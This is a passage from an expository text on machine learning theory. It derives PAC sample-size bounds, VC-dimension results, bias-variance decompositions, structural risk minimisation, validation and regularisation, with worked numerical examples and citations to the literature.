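Suppose that a class H contains |H| rules and that one of them gives the correct label everywhere. Call a rule bad if its true error exceeds ε. A bad rule labels a random example correctly with probability less than 1 − ε, so it fits m independent examples with probability less than (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm). The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, and there are at most |H| bad rules. Therefore

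P(some bad rule fits all m examples) ≤ |H| × e^(−εm)

The right-hand side is at most δ when

m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

With that many examples, and with confidence 1 − δ, every rule that fits them all has a true error of at most ε, so the learner can return any of these rules.

With 2²⁰ rules (about a million), a true error of at most 10% and a confidence of 95%, ln|H| is 13.86 and ln(1/δ) is 3.00, so the formula gives 16.86/0.1, or 169 examples. A single rule fixed before anyone saw the data needs only 30, so choosing among a million rules takes 139 more. Doubling the number of rules adds only seven examples. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9999% brings the total from 169 to 277. Tightening the error limit has a larger effect, since halving ε doubles the number of examples.

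For the class of all 2¹⁰²⁴ rules on ten bits, the formula gives 7,128 examples. That is about seven times the number of possible inputs, so the guarantee has no practical value, as expected from the no-free-lunch theorem.

### Short descriptions and Occam's razor

The argument needs only a count of the candidates, so it also applies to rules written as strings of bits. There are fewer than 2ᵇ strings shorter than b bits. Suppose that someone fixes a language for describing rules before seeing the data, and that a learner then finds a rule that fits all m examples and has a description shorter than b bits. The rule comes from a set of fewer than 2ᵇ candidates, so its true error is at most ε with confidence 1 − δ if

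m ≥ (b ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / ε

For b = 20 this is again 169. The rule then reproduces 169 labels from fewer than 20 bits, whereas listing the labels would take 169 bits.

In *Occam's razor* (1987), Anselm Blumer, Andrzej Ehrenfeucht, David Haussler and Manfred Warmuth built on this argument to prove a theorem in which the description may grow with the data, as long as it grows more slowly than the number of examples. A learner that memorises needs at least one bit per label, so b is at least m and the condition fails for any useful ε. If the description needs at most 20√m bits, the condition holds from about 19,300 examples on, at which point the description is under 2,800 bits long. Finding the shortest rule that fits the data can take impractically long, but the theorem shows that a fast method that always finds a nearly shortest one is enough for fast PAC learning.

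Raymond Board and Leonard Pitt proved a partial converse in 1990. It covers classes in which changing a rule's labels on a finite list of inputs always gives another rule in the class. Their method runs a PAC learner on the sample itself until it finds a rule that makes few mistakes, then appends those mistakes as a list of exceptions. The rule and the list together give a brief description of all the labels. The length of their description depended on δ, and *On the equivalence of Occam algorithms* (Keinath-Esmail, 2023) removed that dependence.

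The statistician Cosma Shalizi argues in *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* (2010) that the theorem does not prove simpler rules are more likely to be true. The proof requires only that there be few descriptions, even if they are long. Any million rules fixed in advance have the same guarantee, even if each takes a gigabyte to write down. *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms* adds that the setting is narrow, with noiseless labels and independent examples from one source. Shalizi's objection seems logically right to me, because although a short rule that fits many examples is probably accurate, it does not follow that a short rule exists or that a longer one that fits is wrong.

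### A second, imaginary sample

The class of straight lines in a plane is infinite, so multiplying by |H|, the number of rules in the class, gives a useless bound. But lines can split the training points into two classes in only finitely many ways, called dichotomies, which suggests counting dichotomies instead of rules. This doesn't work directly, because two lines can agree on every training point and differ elsewhere, so they can have different true errors. Vapnik and Chervonenkis solved this by comparing the training sample with a second sample that exists only in the proof. The number of mistakes on the second sample replaces the true error, so the proof only has to consider a finite set of points.

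Suppose again that some rule in the class is correct everywhere. Let S be the training sample and S′ an imaginary sample, also with m examples, from the same source. If a rule has a true error above ε, it makes more than εm mistakes on S′ on average. Provided m is at least 8/ε, it makes at least εm/2 mistakes there with probability at least 1/2. It follows that

P(some bad rule fits S) ≤ 2 × P(some rule fits S and makes at least εm/2 mistakes on S′)

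Suppose we pair each example in S with the example in the same position in S′, then toss a fair coin for each pair to decide whether its two members trade places. All 2m examples come independently from one source, so the swaps do not change any probability. For a fixed set of 2m examples, a rule that makes at least εm/2 mistakes on them fits S only if every mistake ends up in S′. This is impossible if any pair contains two mistakes. Otherwise, each mistake is in a separate pair and lands in S′ with probability 1/2, independently of the others, so the probability that they all do is at most 2^(−εm/2).

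Rules that give the same labels to all 2m examples also make the same mistakes, so it is enough to add up this chance over dichotomies. Their number is at most the growth function Π(2m), and so

P(some bad rule fits all m examples) ≤ 2 × Π(2m) × 2^(−εm/2)

This has the same form as the bound for finite classes, with Π(2m) in place of |H|. If the VC dimension d is finite, Π(2m) grows only as a polynomial in m while the last factor shrinks exponentially, and the bound tends to zero. If d is infinite, Π(2m) is 2²ᵐ and the bound exceeds 1 for every m. With Sauer's lemma, one can solve for the error. With confidence 1 − δ, every rule in the class that fits all m examples has a true error of at most

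(2/m) × (d log₂(2em/d) + log₂(2/δ))

as Hanneke states it in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning* (2015).

For lines in the plane (d = 3), this gives 729 examples for an error of at most 10% with 95% confidence. Using the exact growth function of lines, N² − N + 2 for N points, lowers the number to 506. A linear unit on 28 by 28 pixel images has 785 weights and needs about 159,000 examples for the same guarantee, or 202 per weight.

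### Uniform convergence

Often no rule in the class fits the data perfectly, because some labels are wrong or the class lacks the true rule, so the learner has to rely on training errors above zero. By the law of large numbers, the training error of a single rule fixed in advance approaches its true error as the number of examples grows. Vapnik and Chervonenkis (1971), in *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities*, asked when this happens for a whole class at once. Uniform convergence means that, with high probability, every rule's training error is within ε of its true error.

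Uniform convergence means that the training error of every rule in the class is within ε of its true error. When this holds, empirical risk minimisation chooses a rule whose true error is at most 2ε above that of the best rule in the class. To see why, let h be the rule with the lowest training error and h* the rule with the lowest true error. The true error of h is at most its training error plus ε. The training error of h is no higher than that of h*, and the training error of h* is at most its true error plus ε.

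The proof by swapping carries over with one change. A coin toss now decides whether a pair adds to or subtracts from the difference between the mistakes on S and those on S′. A sum of m such random signs is rarely large, and for m of at least 2/ε² the result is

P(for some rule, training and true error differ by more than ε) ≤ 4 × Π(2m) × e^(−ε²m/8)

For lines, with ε = 0.1 and 95% confidence, this requires about 20,500 examples, compared with 506 when a perfect rule exists. The main reason is that ε appears squared. When a perfect rule exists, a single mistake eliminates a rule, and a rule with true error ε makes a mistake about once every 1/ε examples. Without a perfect rule, the learner may have to tell a rule that errs 30% of the time from one that errs 31%, which means estimating both rates to within about a percentage point and takes thousands of examples.

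The coin tosses in the proof are the random signs of Rademacher complexity. On average, the largest amount by which any rule's true error exceeds its training error is no more than the class's average Rademacher complexity on m inputs. For lines and 1,000 examples, that complexity is at most 0.17. If the class shatters the inputs, the complexity is 1 and the bound is useless, because the gap between the two errors can never exceed 1.

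A guarantee based on the growth function holds for every source of examples. Vapnik and Chervonenkis also found a condition for a given source, which uses the logarithm of the number of dichotomies the class produces on m random inputs, averaged over samples. Uniform convergence holds if and only if this average divided by m tends to zero as m grows.

### Why infinite VC dimension rules out a guarantee

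In 1989 Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues showed in *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* that, apart from technical conditions, a class is PAC learnable from every source of examples if and only if its VC dimension is finite. Uniform convergence for every source is equivalent to both. The swapping argument proves that finite dimension is sufficient, and the no-free-lunch theorem proves that it is necessary. For any number of examples m, a class of infinite VC dimension shatters some set of more than 2m points. If all examples come from that set, some target in the class leaves the learner with a true error of at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. The sine rule with one parameter has infinite VC dimension, so it is not PAC learnable.

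A similar argument shows how many examples a class of finite dimension d needs. Take d points that the class shatters, give one of them probability 1 − 8ε, and share the remaining 8ε equally among the other d − 1. A sample of (d − 1)/(32ε) examples lands on these rare points (d − 1)/4 times on average, so on average at least three quarters of them remain unseen. The class contains every labelling of the unseen points, so the learner mislabels half of them, averaged over targets. Its error is then at least 8ε × 3/4 × 1/2 = 3ε. Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and colleagues proved a bound of this kind in *A General Lower Bound on the Number of Examples Needed for Learning*. Together with an earlier result on confidence, it means that for ε up to 1/8 and δ up to 1/100, every learner needs at least

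max{ (d − 1)/(32ε), ((1 − ε)/ε) × ln(1/δ) }

examples on some problem. The term with ln(1/δ) comes from the chance that the sample misses a region where two rules differ. Since the number of examples needed grows in proportion to d, a larger class has a real cost in the worst case.

### Baum and Haussler's sample sizes for networks

Baum and Haussler used this theory to ask how many examples a network of N threshold units and W weights needs. Suppose that

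m ≥ (32W/ε) × ln(32N/ε)

and that training finds weights that classify at least a share 1 − ε/2 of the examples correctly. Then the true error is at most ε with confidence at least 1 − 8e^(−1.5W). The result allows some training errors, yet the number grows with 1/ε (times a logarithm) and not with 1/ε². The proof uses a theorem of Vapnik's on relative deviations. A network that violates the guarantee must have a training error at most half its true error, and when mistakes are rare, a sample can rule out a discrepancy of that size with far fewer examples than it takes to measure a small absolute difference.

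With W = 1,000, N = 50 and ε = 0.1, the bound is 320,000 × ln(16,000), or about 3.1 million examples. The failure probability is then below 8e^(−1500), far lower than anyone needs. For 95% confidence, the same proof gives a bound of about 2.1 million.

Baum and Haussler also proved a lower bound for fully connected networks with one hidden layer. If the network has n inputs and k hidden units, a learner with fewer than about kn/(32ε) examples has at least a 1% chance of ending with an error above ε on some source of examples that the network could classify perfectly. A network with 18 inputs and 49 hidden units has 981 weights, close to the size in the example above. Its lower bound at ε = 0.1 is 270 examples, and its upper bound is about 3 million, some 11,000 times as many.

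Without constants and logarithms, both bounds are W/ε. At 90% accuracy this means ten examples per weight, a rule of thumb that the engineer Bernard Widrow had suggested in 1987. For 1,000 weights the rule gives 10,000 examples, about 1/310 of the number proven sufficient. Baum and Haussler thought the rule worked fairly well in practice. They called the constant 32 "undoubtedly" an overestimate and expected the true constants to be closer to 1. The figure of ten per weight therefore rests on experience, and the theorem supports only the claim that the number of examples grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights and to 1/ε.

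For some architectures, the logarithm in the bound is at least partly necessary. In the worst case, every learner needs on the order of d/ε examples, where d is the VC dimension. Maass's networks have a VC dimension of order W log W, so the number of examples they need grows faster than W/ε.

Baum and Haussler's guarantee also extends to training methods that set most weights to zero. If a network starts with E′ connections and training leaves only a few in use, W and N count only the weights and units still in use, and the logarithm becomes ln(32NE′/ε). For a network with 100,000 connections that ends with 1,000 weights and 50 units in use, about 6.8 million examples are sufficient. This is only about twice the number for a network of that final size chosen in advance, because the choice of which connections to keep affects only the logarithm.

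### The optimal number of examples

In the classical theory, when the class contains a perfect rule, a learner that returns any rule that fits the data needs at most on the order of (d log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε examples, and the lower bound is on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε. Hanneke constructed a learner that achieves the lower bound up to a constant factor. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) explains that the extra log(1/ε) is unavoidable in general for any learner that must return a rule from the class.

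A small example shows where the logarithm comes from. Suppose that there are 101 inputs and that each rule in the class labels exactly one of them 1, so the VC dimension is 1. Let the true rule's special input never occur and the other 100 be equally likely, so that every training label is 0. A learner that has to return a rule from the class must choose an input to label 1, and any input it has not seen is consistent with the data. A wrong choice gives a true error of 1/100. To rule out every wrong choice, the learner has to see all 100 inputs, which takes 519 examples on average. For k inputs the number grows as k ln k, which is about (1/ε) ln(1/ε) when ε is just below 1/k. A learner that can also return the rule labelling every input 0, which is outside the class, would have no error here.

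Voting gets close to that answer without being given it in advance. With 201 examples, a learner that guesses at random among the unseen inputs picks a wrong one more than 90% of the time. If it trains three rules on 67 examples each and takes a majority vote, the vote is wrong only where two rules put their 1 on the same wrong input, which happens about 3% of the time.

The general argument, which Hans Simon introduced and Hanneke extended, is similar. If one rule errs on a large region, another rule's training data probably include many examples from that region. The second rule fits those examples, so it errs on only a small part of the region, and the two rules seldom make the same mistake.

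Hanneke's learner trains a rule on each of many overlapping subsamples, 729 of them for 4,096 examples. Larsen (2022), in *Bagging is an Optimal PAC Learner*, noted that this had little effect on practice, partly because of the computation required. He proved that bagging is also optimal. This much older and widely taught method trains each rule on a random selection from the training data, with repeats allowed, and takes a vote. Rawal and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *Majority-of-Three is Optimal*, proved that three rules trained on separate thirds of the data are enough. The table's figures for the number of rules and the data used for each come from *Learning with Monotone Adversarial Corruptions* (2026).

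| Learner | Number of rules that vote, for m examples | Training data for each rule |
|---|---|---|
| Hanneke's | about m^0.79 | at least m/2 |
| Bagging | proportional to log(m/δ) | proportional to m |
| Majority of three | 3 | m/3 |

These theorems describe how the number of examples grows, but their constants are too large for practical use. For lines in the plane at 10% error and 95% confidence, Hanneke's explicit formula gives about 160,000 examples, and the constant in Rawal and Zhivotovskiy's proof gives about 600 million. The older bound, which holds for any rule that fits the examples, gives 729, and it stays below Hanneke's unless the examples outnumber the VC dimension by a factor of more than 2⁸⁹⁰. Hanneke acknowledged that his constants were large and suggested refining them as the next step.

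When no rule in the class is perfect and nothing limits how bad the best one is, fitting is optimal. As Ben-David and colleagues recount, empirical risk minimisation needs on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε² examples to come within ε of the best rule, and no learner does better in general. Between these cases the answer depends on L*, the true error of the best rule in the class. Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm*, constructed a learner whose true error exceeds L* by at most a constant times

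√(L*(d + log(1/δ))/m) + (d + log(1/δ))/m

which matches the lower bound for every value of L*. Leaving out the constant and the confidence term, take d = 1,000 and m = 100,000. The excess error is 1% if L* is 0, 2% if L* is 1%, and 6% if L* is 25%. The known guarantee for plain fitting is worse by logarithmic factors, which matter most when L* is small.

Ben-David and colleagues studied another intermediate case, in which every input has one definite label but no rule in the class need be right everywhere. If any two rules in the class differ on at most K inputs, then, up to logarithmic factors, the number of examples needed grows as 1/ε instead of 1/ε², and is about K^(1/3) × d^(2/3) / ε when K is at least d. Their learner uses the rule with the lowest training error, except on inputs in the training data, where it repeats the stored label. Memorising does no harm here, because the labels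 contain no noise. If K is infinite, as it is for lines, some problems still require on the order of 1/ε² examples.

### What a worst-case guarantee implies

All these sample sizes are for the worst-case source of examples, and a particular source may need far fewer. For the class of eight simple rules on three bits, the finite-class formula gives 51 examples for 10% error and 95% confidence. If all eight inputs are equally likely, however, every wrong rule differs from the true one on at least half of them, so it fits m examples with probability at most 1/2ᵐ. The probability that any of the seven wrong rules fits is therefore at most 7/2ᵐ, which falls below 5% at m = 8. With eight examples, the learner finds the true rule exactly with more than 95% confidence.

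Fixing the source also changes which classes are learnable. Kulkarni (1989), in *On Metric Entropy, Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension, and Learnability for a Class of Distributions*, describes a result by Gyora Benedek and Alon Itai for learners whose inputs come from one fixed distribution. The condition for learnability is that, for every ε, some finite set of rules includes one within ε of each rule in the class, where distance is the probability that two rules disagree. The sine rule meets this condition if the inputs are whole numbers with a known distribution, even though it shatters the whole numbers 2, 4, 8 and so on. Some finite set of inputs has nearly all the probability, and the rule produces only finitely many labellings of that set.

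Low capacity relative to the number of examples is therefore sufficient for a small generalisation gap, but not necessary. With high capacity the guarantee disappears, and the lower bounds show only that each learner fails on some problem, which may not be the one at hand. For a linear unit that fits all of 1,000 images of 28 by 28 pixels, the upper bound on the true error at 95% confidence is about 4.4, which is uninformative because an error probability cannot exceed 1. For the class of all 256 rules on three bits, the finite-class formula gives 86 examples at 10% error and 95% confidence, but the learner that could choose any of those rules and preferred the eight simple ones found the true rule from six examples.

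## Choosing how much capacity to allow

A small class needs fewer examples than a large one, but it may contain no good rule. The right amount of capacity therefore depends on both the problem and the amount of data.

### Approximation error and estimation error

Let h be the rule that a learner returns and h* the best rule in its class. Let the Bayes error be the lowest true error that any rule can achieve, inside the class or outside it. The learner's excess error then splits into two parts:

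true error(h) − Bayes error = [true error(h) − true error(h*)] + [true error(h*) − Bayes error]

The first bracket is the estimation error, the extra error from having only a finite sample with which to find the best rule in the class. The second bracket is the approximation error, the extra error from leaving better rules out of the class. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David include the Bayes error in the approximation error, which makes no difference when the labels contain no noise. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) describes the usual pattern, in which a larger class lowers the approximation error and raises the estimation error.

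The three-bit example shows both approximation error and estimation error. When the true rule is "first bit and second bit", the learner with eight simple rules returns the best rule in its class, so its true error of 1/4 is all approximation error. The learner with all 256 rules does better on this target, with an average true error of 1/8, all of it estimation error. When the true rule is "copy the first bit", the learner with eight rules makes no error, and the learner with all 256 still averages 1/8.

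### Bias and variance

A similar split applies when the learner predicts a number and squared error measures the mistake. Let f*(x) be the average value of y at the input x, which is the best possible prediction there. Let f_D(x) be the prediction after training on a data set D, and let f̄(x) be the average of f_D(x) over all training sets of the same size. Then

y − f_D(x) = [y − f*(x)] + [f*(x) − f̄(x)] + [f̄(x) − f_D(x)]

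Squaring the right-hand side gives three squares and three cross products. The cross products all average to zero, because y − f*(x) averages to zero over new examples whatever D is, f̄(x) − f_D(x) averages to zero over training sets, and f*(x) − f̄(x) is a constant at a given x. This leaves

E[(y − f_D(x))²] = E[(y − f*(x))²] + (f*(x) − f̄(x))² + E[(f_D(x) − f̄(x))²]

The three terms are noise, squared bias and variance. No learner can remove the noise. The squared bias is the error of the average prediction, and the variance is how much the prediction changes from one training set to another. "Bias" here has a narrower meaning than in "inductive bias".

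*Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma* (Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat, 1992) applied this decomposition to neural networks. Statisticians had known of the tension between bias and variance since at least the early 1950s, when Ulf Grenander called it an "uncertainty principle". Geman and colleagues illustrated it with two extreme ways to fit a curve to noisy points. A curve chosen in advance has no variance, because it ignores the data, but it is probably wrong. A curve through every point has no bias at those points, but its variance there equals the full variance of the noise. They expected small networks to have high bias and large ones to have high variance, and concluded that networks could learn complex tasks only if designers built suitable biases into them.

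The two decompositions differ, though many authors treat them as one. *Statistical Learning Theory*, for instance, describes variance as the statistician's name for estimation error and bias as the name for approximation error. Brown and Ali (2024) worked out the differences in *Bias/Variance is not the same as Approximation/Estimation*. Approximation and estimation error compare one trained rule with the best rule in the class, and they apply to any measure of error. Bias and variance compare predictions across many training sets, and the formula above fails when error is measured as the share of misclassified examples. If most training sets lead to the wrong label for an input, more variation in the predictions across training sets can reduce a classifier's error on that input.

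Brown and Ali proved that, for squared error and a broad family of related measures,

bias = approximation error + estimation bias

variance = estimation variance + optimisation error

Here "bias" means the squared term. The estimation bias is the true error of the average predictor minus that of the best rule in the class, and the estimation variance is the rest of the expected estimation error. The optimisation error is the error added when training doesn't reach the lowest training error. The estimation bias can be negative, because the average of several rules may lie outside the class. For example, a regression stump predicts one number below a threshold and another above it. The average of two stumps with thresholds at 1.6 and 2.1 takes three values, but a single stump can take only two. When Brown and Ali fitted regression trees of increasing depth to artificial data, the bias fell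 to zero after depth 6, while the approximation error stayed above zero. A bias of zero therefore doesn't prove that the class contains the true rule. For ordinary least squares, the two decompositions give the same numbers.

### The best size grows with the data

Suppose a least-squares model has k parameters and n training examples, and the noise in each label has a variance of 1. The fit keeps the part of the noise that lies in the k dimensions the model can express and removes the rest. The remaining noise has a total variance of k across the n training inputs, so the average variance of the predictions at those inputs is k/n. The table adds this variance to illustrative values for the squared bias.

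| Parameters k | Squared bias | Variance, n = 20 | Total, n = 20 | Variance, n = 200 | Total, n = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.05 | 4.05 | 0.005 | 4.005 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.10 | 1.60 | 0.010 | 1.510 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.015 | 0.215 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.020 | 0.120 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.025 | 0.105 |

With 20 examples, the total error is lowest at four parameters, and with 200 it is lowest at five. Each extra parameter adds 1/n to the variance, so it is worth adding only if it lowers the squared bias by more than 1/n. The fifth parameter lowers the squared bias by 0.02, so it is worth adding only with more than 50 examples. With 20 examples, the five-parameter model can come closer to the truth, but the four-parameter model has a lower total error. As k increases, the total error falls and then rises, which gives the U-shaped curve found in textbooks.

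### Measured curves

Geman and colleagues measured bias and variance by training on many data sets from the same source. In one experiment, each of 100 training sets held 100 points from a rectangle that a sine curve divides into two classes. They predicted each label by averaging the labels of the k nearest training points, for k from 1 to 10. Averaging over more neighbours reduces capacity, and as k rose, the bias increased and the variance fell. When the curve alone determined the label, the error was lowest at two or three neighbours. When they made labels near the curve uncertain, it was lowest at eight or nine. Neural networks followed the same pattern, with 15 hidden units (units between the input and the output) doing best on the clear labels and a single hidden unit doing best on the uncertain ones.

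They then used 1,200 handwritten digits, each an image of 16 by 16 black or white pixels, and made the task harder by flipping each pixel with 20% probability. The learners trained on random sets of 200 digits and predicted 600 others. Nearest-neighbour averaging again gave a clear U-shaped curve. A network with four hidden units showed a U-shaped curve over training time. Its error on new digits was lowest after about 100 training steps and then rose, although its fit to the training data kept improving. Longer training had raised the network's effective capacity without changing its size.

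Polynomials show the same effect. Caruana, Lawrence and Giles, in *Overfitting in Neural Nets*, fitted polynomials to 21 noisy points from a sine wave. The order-2 polynomial was too inflexible to follow the wave, while the order-10 polynomial fitted well. The order-20 polynomial, which has as many coefficients as there were points, matched the training data but swung away from the wave between the points.

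One experiment separates the effect of capacity from the effect of the target. Morin, Byeon and colleagues (2026), in *On the Sample Efficiency of Inverse Dynamics Models for Semi-Supervised Imitation Learning*, trained models to copy an expert's moves through mazes of up to 50 by 50 squares. A behaviour-cloning policy predicts the expert's move from the current position, while an inverse dynamics model predicts it from the current position and the next one. An inverse dynamics model can act as a policy if something else supplies the next position, and here the researchers supplied the correct one. They built each kind of model in two sizes, a linear classifier with at most 20 parameters and a network with about 41,000. They trained on varying shares of the maze's positions, repeated each run five times, and tested on all positions.

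With little data, the linear inverse dynamics model beat the large one, and with enough data it reached perfect accuracy. The linear behaviour-cloning policy never did, even after training on every position in the maze, so its failure was approximation error. Subtracting the current position from the next gives (1, 0) for a step to the right, (−1, 0) for a step to the left, and so on. A linear classifier can tell these apart, but no linear rule gives the route through a complicated maze. The experiment compared only two model sizes, so it shows that capacity can be too small or too large, but not how performance changes in between.

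Morin and colleagues also tried a version in which the agent sometimes stayed in place regardless of the chosen move. This made the true inverse dynamics rule nonlinear, but the linear model still performed very well. When examples are scarce, a model class that does not contain the true rule but approximates it closely can be a good choice.

### Structural risk minimisation

The true error curve is invisible to the learner, so it needs some other way to find the lowest point. Structural risk minimisation, which Vapnik developed from the VC bounds, estimates the curve from the training data alone. Guyon, Vapnik and colleagues (1991), in *Structural Risk Minimization for Character Recognition*, described it as matching a classifier's capacity to the amount of training data and applied it to linear classifiers of handwritten digits. It works as follows:

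1. Before seeing the data, choose a sequence of classes, each containing the one before.
2. Divide the acceptable failure probability δ among the classes, so that the bounds for all of them hold at once with confidence 1 − δ.
3. In each class, find the rule with the lowest training error.
4. Add the class's allowance for its capacity, which the VC bound supplies.
5. Return the rule with the lowest sum.

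For m examples, a class of VC dimension d and a failure probability δ′, the allowance is

√( 8 × (d ln(2em/d) + ln(4/δ′)) / m )

Suppose the classes are boundaries in the plane given by polynomials of degree 1 to 4, which have 3, 6, 10 and 15 weights. The VC dimension of each class equals its number of weights. The table uses invented training errors, the same for both sample sizes, and an overall confidence of 95%.

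| Degree | Weights | Training error | Allowance, 20,000 examples | Bound | Allowance, 200,000 examples | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 25% | 12.2% | 37.2% | 4.2% | 29.2% |
| 2 | 6 | 12% | 16.1% | 28.1% | 5.6% | 17.6% |
| 3 | 10 | 10% | 19.9% | 29.9% | 7.0% | 17.0% |
| 4 | 15 | 9% | 23.6% | 32.6% | 8.3% | 17.3% |

The method picks degree 2 with 20,000 examples and degree 3 with 200,000. As with least squares, more data justify more capacity.

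### Validation

The alternative is to measure the errors. A practitioner holds back part of the data as a validation set, trains one rule from each class on the rest, and keeps the rule with the lowest error on the validation set. Since the trained rules do not depend on the held-out examples, they behave like a finite class chosen in advance. With K rules and v held-out examples, every rule's validation error is within

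√( (ln K + ln(2/δ)) / (2v) )

of its true error with confidence 1 − δ. For the four polynomial rules, 2,000 held-out examples and 95% confidence, this is 3.6 percentage points, compared with allowances of 12 to 24 points from the VC bound. The formula does not contain the VC dimension, so it is the same for a model with 15 weights as for one with 15 billion. Comparing a million rules on the same 2,000 examples raises the margin only to 6.6 points. If the true errors in the example were close to the training errors, validation would usually choose degree 3 or 4 from 20,000 examples, where structural risk minimisation chose degree 2.

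Held-out examples do not help to train the rules. Cross-validation reduces this loss of training data by rotating the held-out part. In the version that Geman and colleagues describe, the learner trains once for each example, leaving that example out and then predicting it, and the class's score is the average error. Kearns, in *A Bound on the Error of Cross Validation*, analysed how much data to hold out in terms of how quickly approximation and estimation error change with the size of the class.

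Validation also adapts to the problem. In *An Experimental and Theoretical Comparison of Model Selection Methods*, Kearns, Mansour and colleagues (1997) proved that any method based on a penalty for capacity does badly on at least one of two particular types of problem, while validation does well on both. Penalty-based methods use only the training errors, the sizes of the classes and the number of examples. If two sources of data produce the same training errors but different true errors, such a method chooses the same class for both, whereas a validation set reveals the difference.

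Abu-Mostafa and co-authors argue in their textbook that the VC bound tends to be equally loose for different models, and so remains useful for comparing them. In the polynomial example, however, the allowance for degree 4 is 11 points larger than for degree 1, and the choice of degree depends on these differences. For a network with more weights than examples, the bound can exceed 100% whatever the training error. For these reasons, practitioners mostly use validation. Structural risk minimisation still has the advantages of training on all the data and needing no held-out examples for its guarantee.

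### Regularisation

Capacity need not come in steps. Regularisation is any addition to training that favours simpler rules, and a common form adds a penalty on large weights. The learner then minimises

training loss + λ × (sum of squared weights)

where the loss is usually the sum of squared errors and the number λ sets the strength of the penalty. For a linear model, this gives the same answer as minimising the training loss over only those rules whose squared weights sum to at most some limit. A larger λ corresponds to a lower limit. The classes for different limits are nested, so choosing λ amounts to choosing a class from a continuous sequence instead of a short list.

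The simplest case is estimating one number w from n noisy measurements with a noise variance of 1. Without a penalty, the best fit is the average of the measurements, which has no bias and a variance of 1/n. With the penalty, the estimate is the average multiplied by n/(n + λ), which pulls it towards zero. If w is 1, n is 4 and λ is 1, the factor is 0.8. The squared bias is 0.2² = 0.04 and the variance is 0.8² × 0.25 = 0.16, so the total error is 0.20, compared with 0.25 without the penalty. With 40 measurements, the penalty lowers the error only from 0.0250 to 0.0244, because the variance is already small. If w is 3 and n is 4, the squared bias rises to 0.36 and the total error to 0.52, about twice the error without a penalty. Since the best λ depends on the unknown w, practitioners usually choose it by validation.

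Geman and colleagues noted that other settings play the same role as the number of weights in a network, such as the number of neighbours in nearest-neighbour averaging or the limit on how sharply a fitted curve may bend.

### When variance stops rising

The decomposition into bias and variance is an identity, and it does not require either to rise when the other falls. The U-shaped curve follows only if variance keeps growing with model size, by enough to outweigh the fall in bias. This assumption about the learner holds for nearest-neighbour averaging and for least squares with fewer parameters than examples, but Geman and colleagues' results for neural networks were less clear. In their digit experiment, variance dipped for the largest networks, which had up to 24 hidden units. They attributed this to incomplete training and early stopping, and kept their view that variance rises with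 size.

In *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019), Neal disputed this reading and reported measurements that Neal and six colleagues had first published in *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2018). They used networks with one hidden layer and three standard sets of labelled images, including the handwritten digits of MNIST. For each width, they trained 50 networks, each on its own random resampling of the training data, and usually kept training long after the networks fitted every training example. Both bias and variance fell as the networks grew wider, even with only 100 training images, where a rise in variance should be easiest to see.

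Neal and colleagues then split the variance into a part due to the choice of training data and a part due to randomness in training, such as the random starting weights. They trained 100 networks for each width, using ten random starts for each of ten data sets. As width increased, the part due to the data rose slowly and then levelled off. The part due to training fell, and the total variance fell with it. Networks that started from different random weights made increasingly similar predictions as they got wider.

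The 50 training sets were resampled from one original set, so they only approximate fresh data. With 100 images, the bias fell steadily only when the researchers tuned the training step size separately for each width. The pattern also differed when they made networks deeper instead of wider. The measurements still refute the claim that lowering bias always increases variance.

In least squares, the average variance at the training inputs is k/n up to k = n, after which it can stop growing. Beyond that point many exact fits exist, and gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that reduces the error fastest, finds the one closest to its starting weights. Neal and colleagues showed that the average variance at the training inputs due to noise in the labels is then r/n, where r is the number of independent directions in those inputs. Since r cannot exceed n, this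 variance never rises above 1, however many parameters the model has. On new inputs, however, the variance can peak sharply near k = n and then fall, a pattern related to double descent.

Later work on large networks also found no simple trade-off between bias and variance. Chen, Lukasik and colleagues (2024), in *On Bias-Variance Alignment in Deep Models*, measured both for individual examples across groups of deep classifiers. On correctly classified examples, the squared bias was about equal to the variance, so examples with more of one also had more of the other.

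Caruana and colleagues had already found that making a network larger than necessary does little harm to its predictions. On the 21 points on which the polynomial of order 20 had failed, a network with 151 weights fitted the wave well. They then trained networks with 2 to 800 hidden units on seven problems, with 100 to 1,000 examples each, and kept each network from the point in training where it predicted best. Networks that were slightly too small predicted worse than networks that were far too large. The largest networks did worse than smaller ones on only three of the seven problems, and the difference was so small that it took many repeated runs to confirm.

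## Restricting a neural network: fewer, shared and smaller weights

Caruana and colleagues kept the version of each large network from the point in training where it predicted best. This is a form of early stopping, which itself restricts a network. Designers can also remove weights, or make many connections share one weight. Both methods lower the bounds on the VC dimension, so the classical guarantees apply to them directly. Stopping early and penalising large weights leave the number of weights unchanged, so explaining why they help takes a different kind of bound, which depends on the size of the weights and on how clearly the network separates the classes.

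### Fewer weights

A designer who does not know how complicated the right rule is may start with a network that is too large and remove unneeded parts. Baum and Haussler cite 1987 proposals of this kind by David Rumelhart and Geoffrey Hinton, which set as many weights as possible to zero and drop any unit with no incoming weights left. In the earlier example, having to choose which connections to keep only about doubled the number of examples needed, because the logarithm of the number of ways to choose 1,000 connections from 100,000 is at most 1,000 × ln(100,000), or about 11.5 for each weight kept.

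The practical question is which weights to delete. Small weights are an obvious choice, but a small weight can matter if the training loss is very sensitive to it. Le Cun, Denker and Solla (1990), in *Optimal Brain Damage*, measured a weight's importance by how much the loss rises when the weight becomes zero. They called this its saliency and estimated it from the curvature of the loss:

saliency of weight k = h × u² / 2

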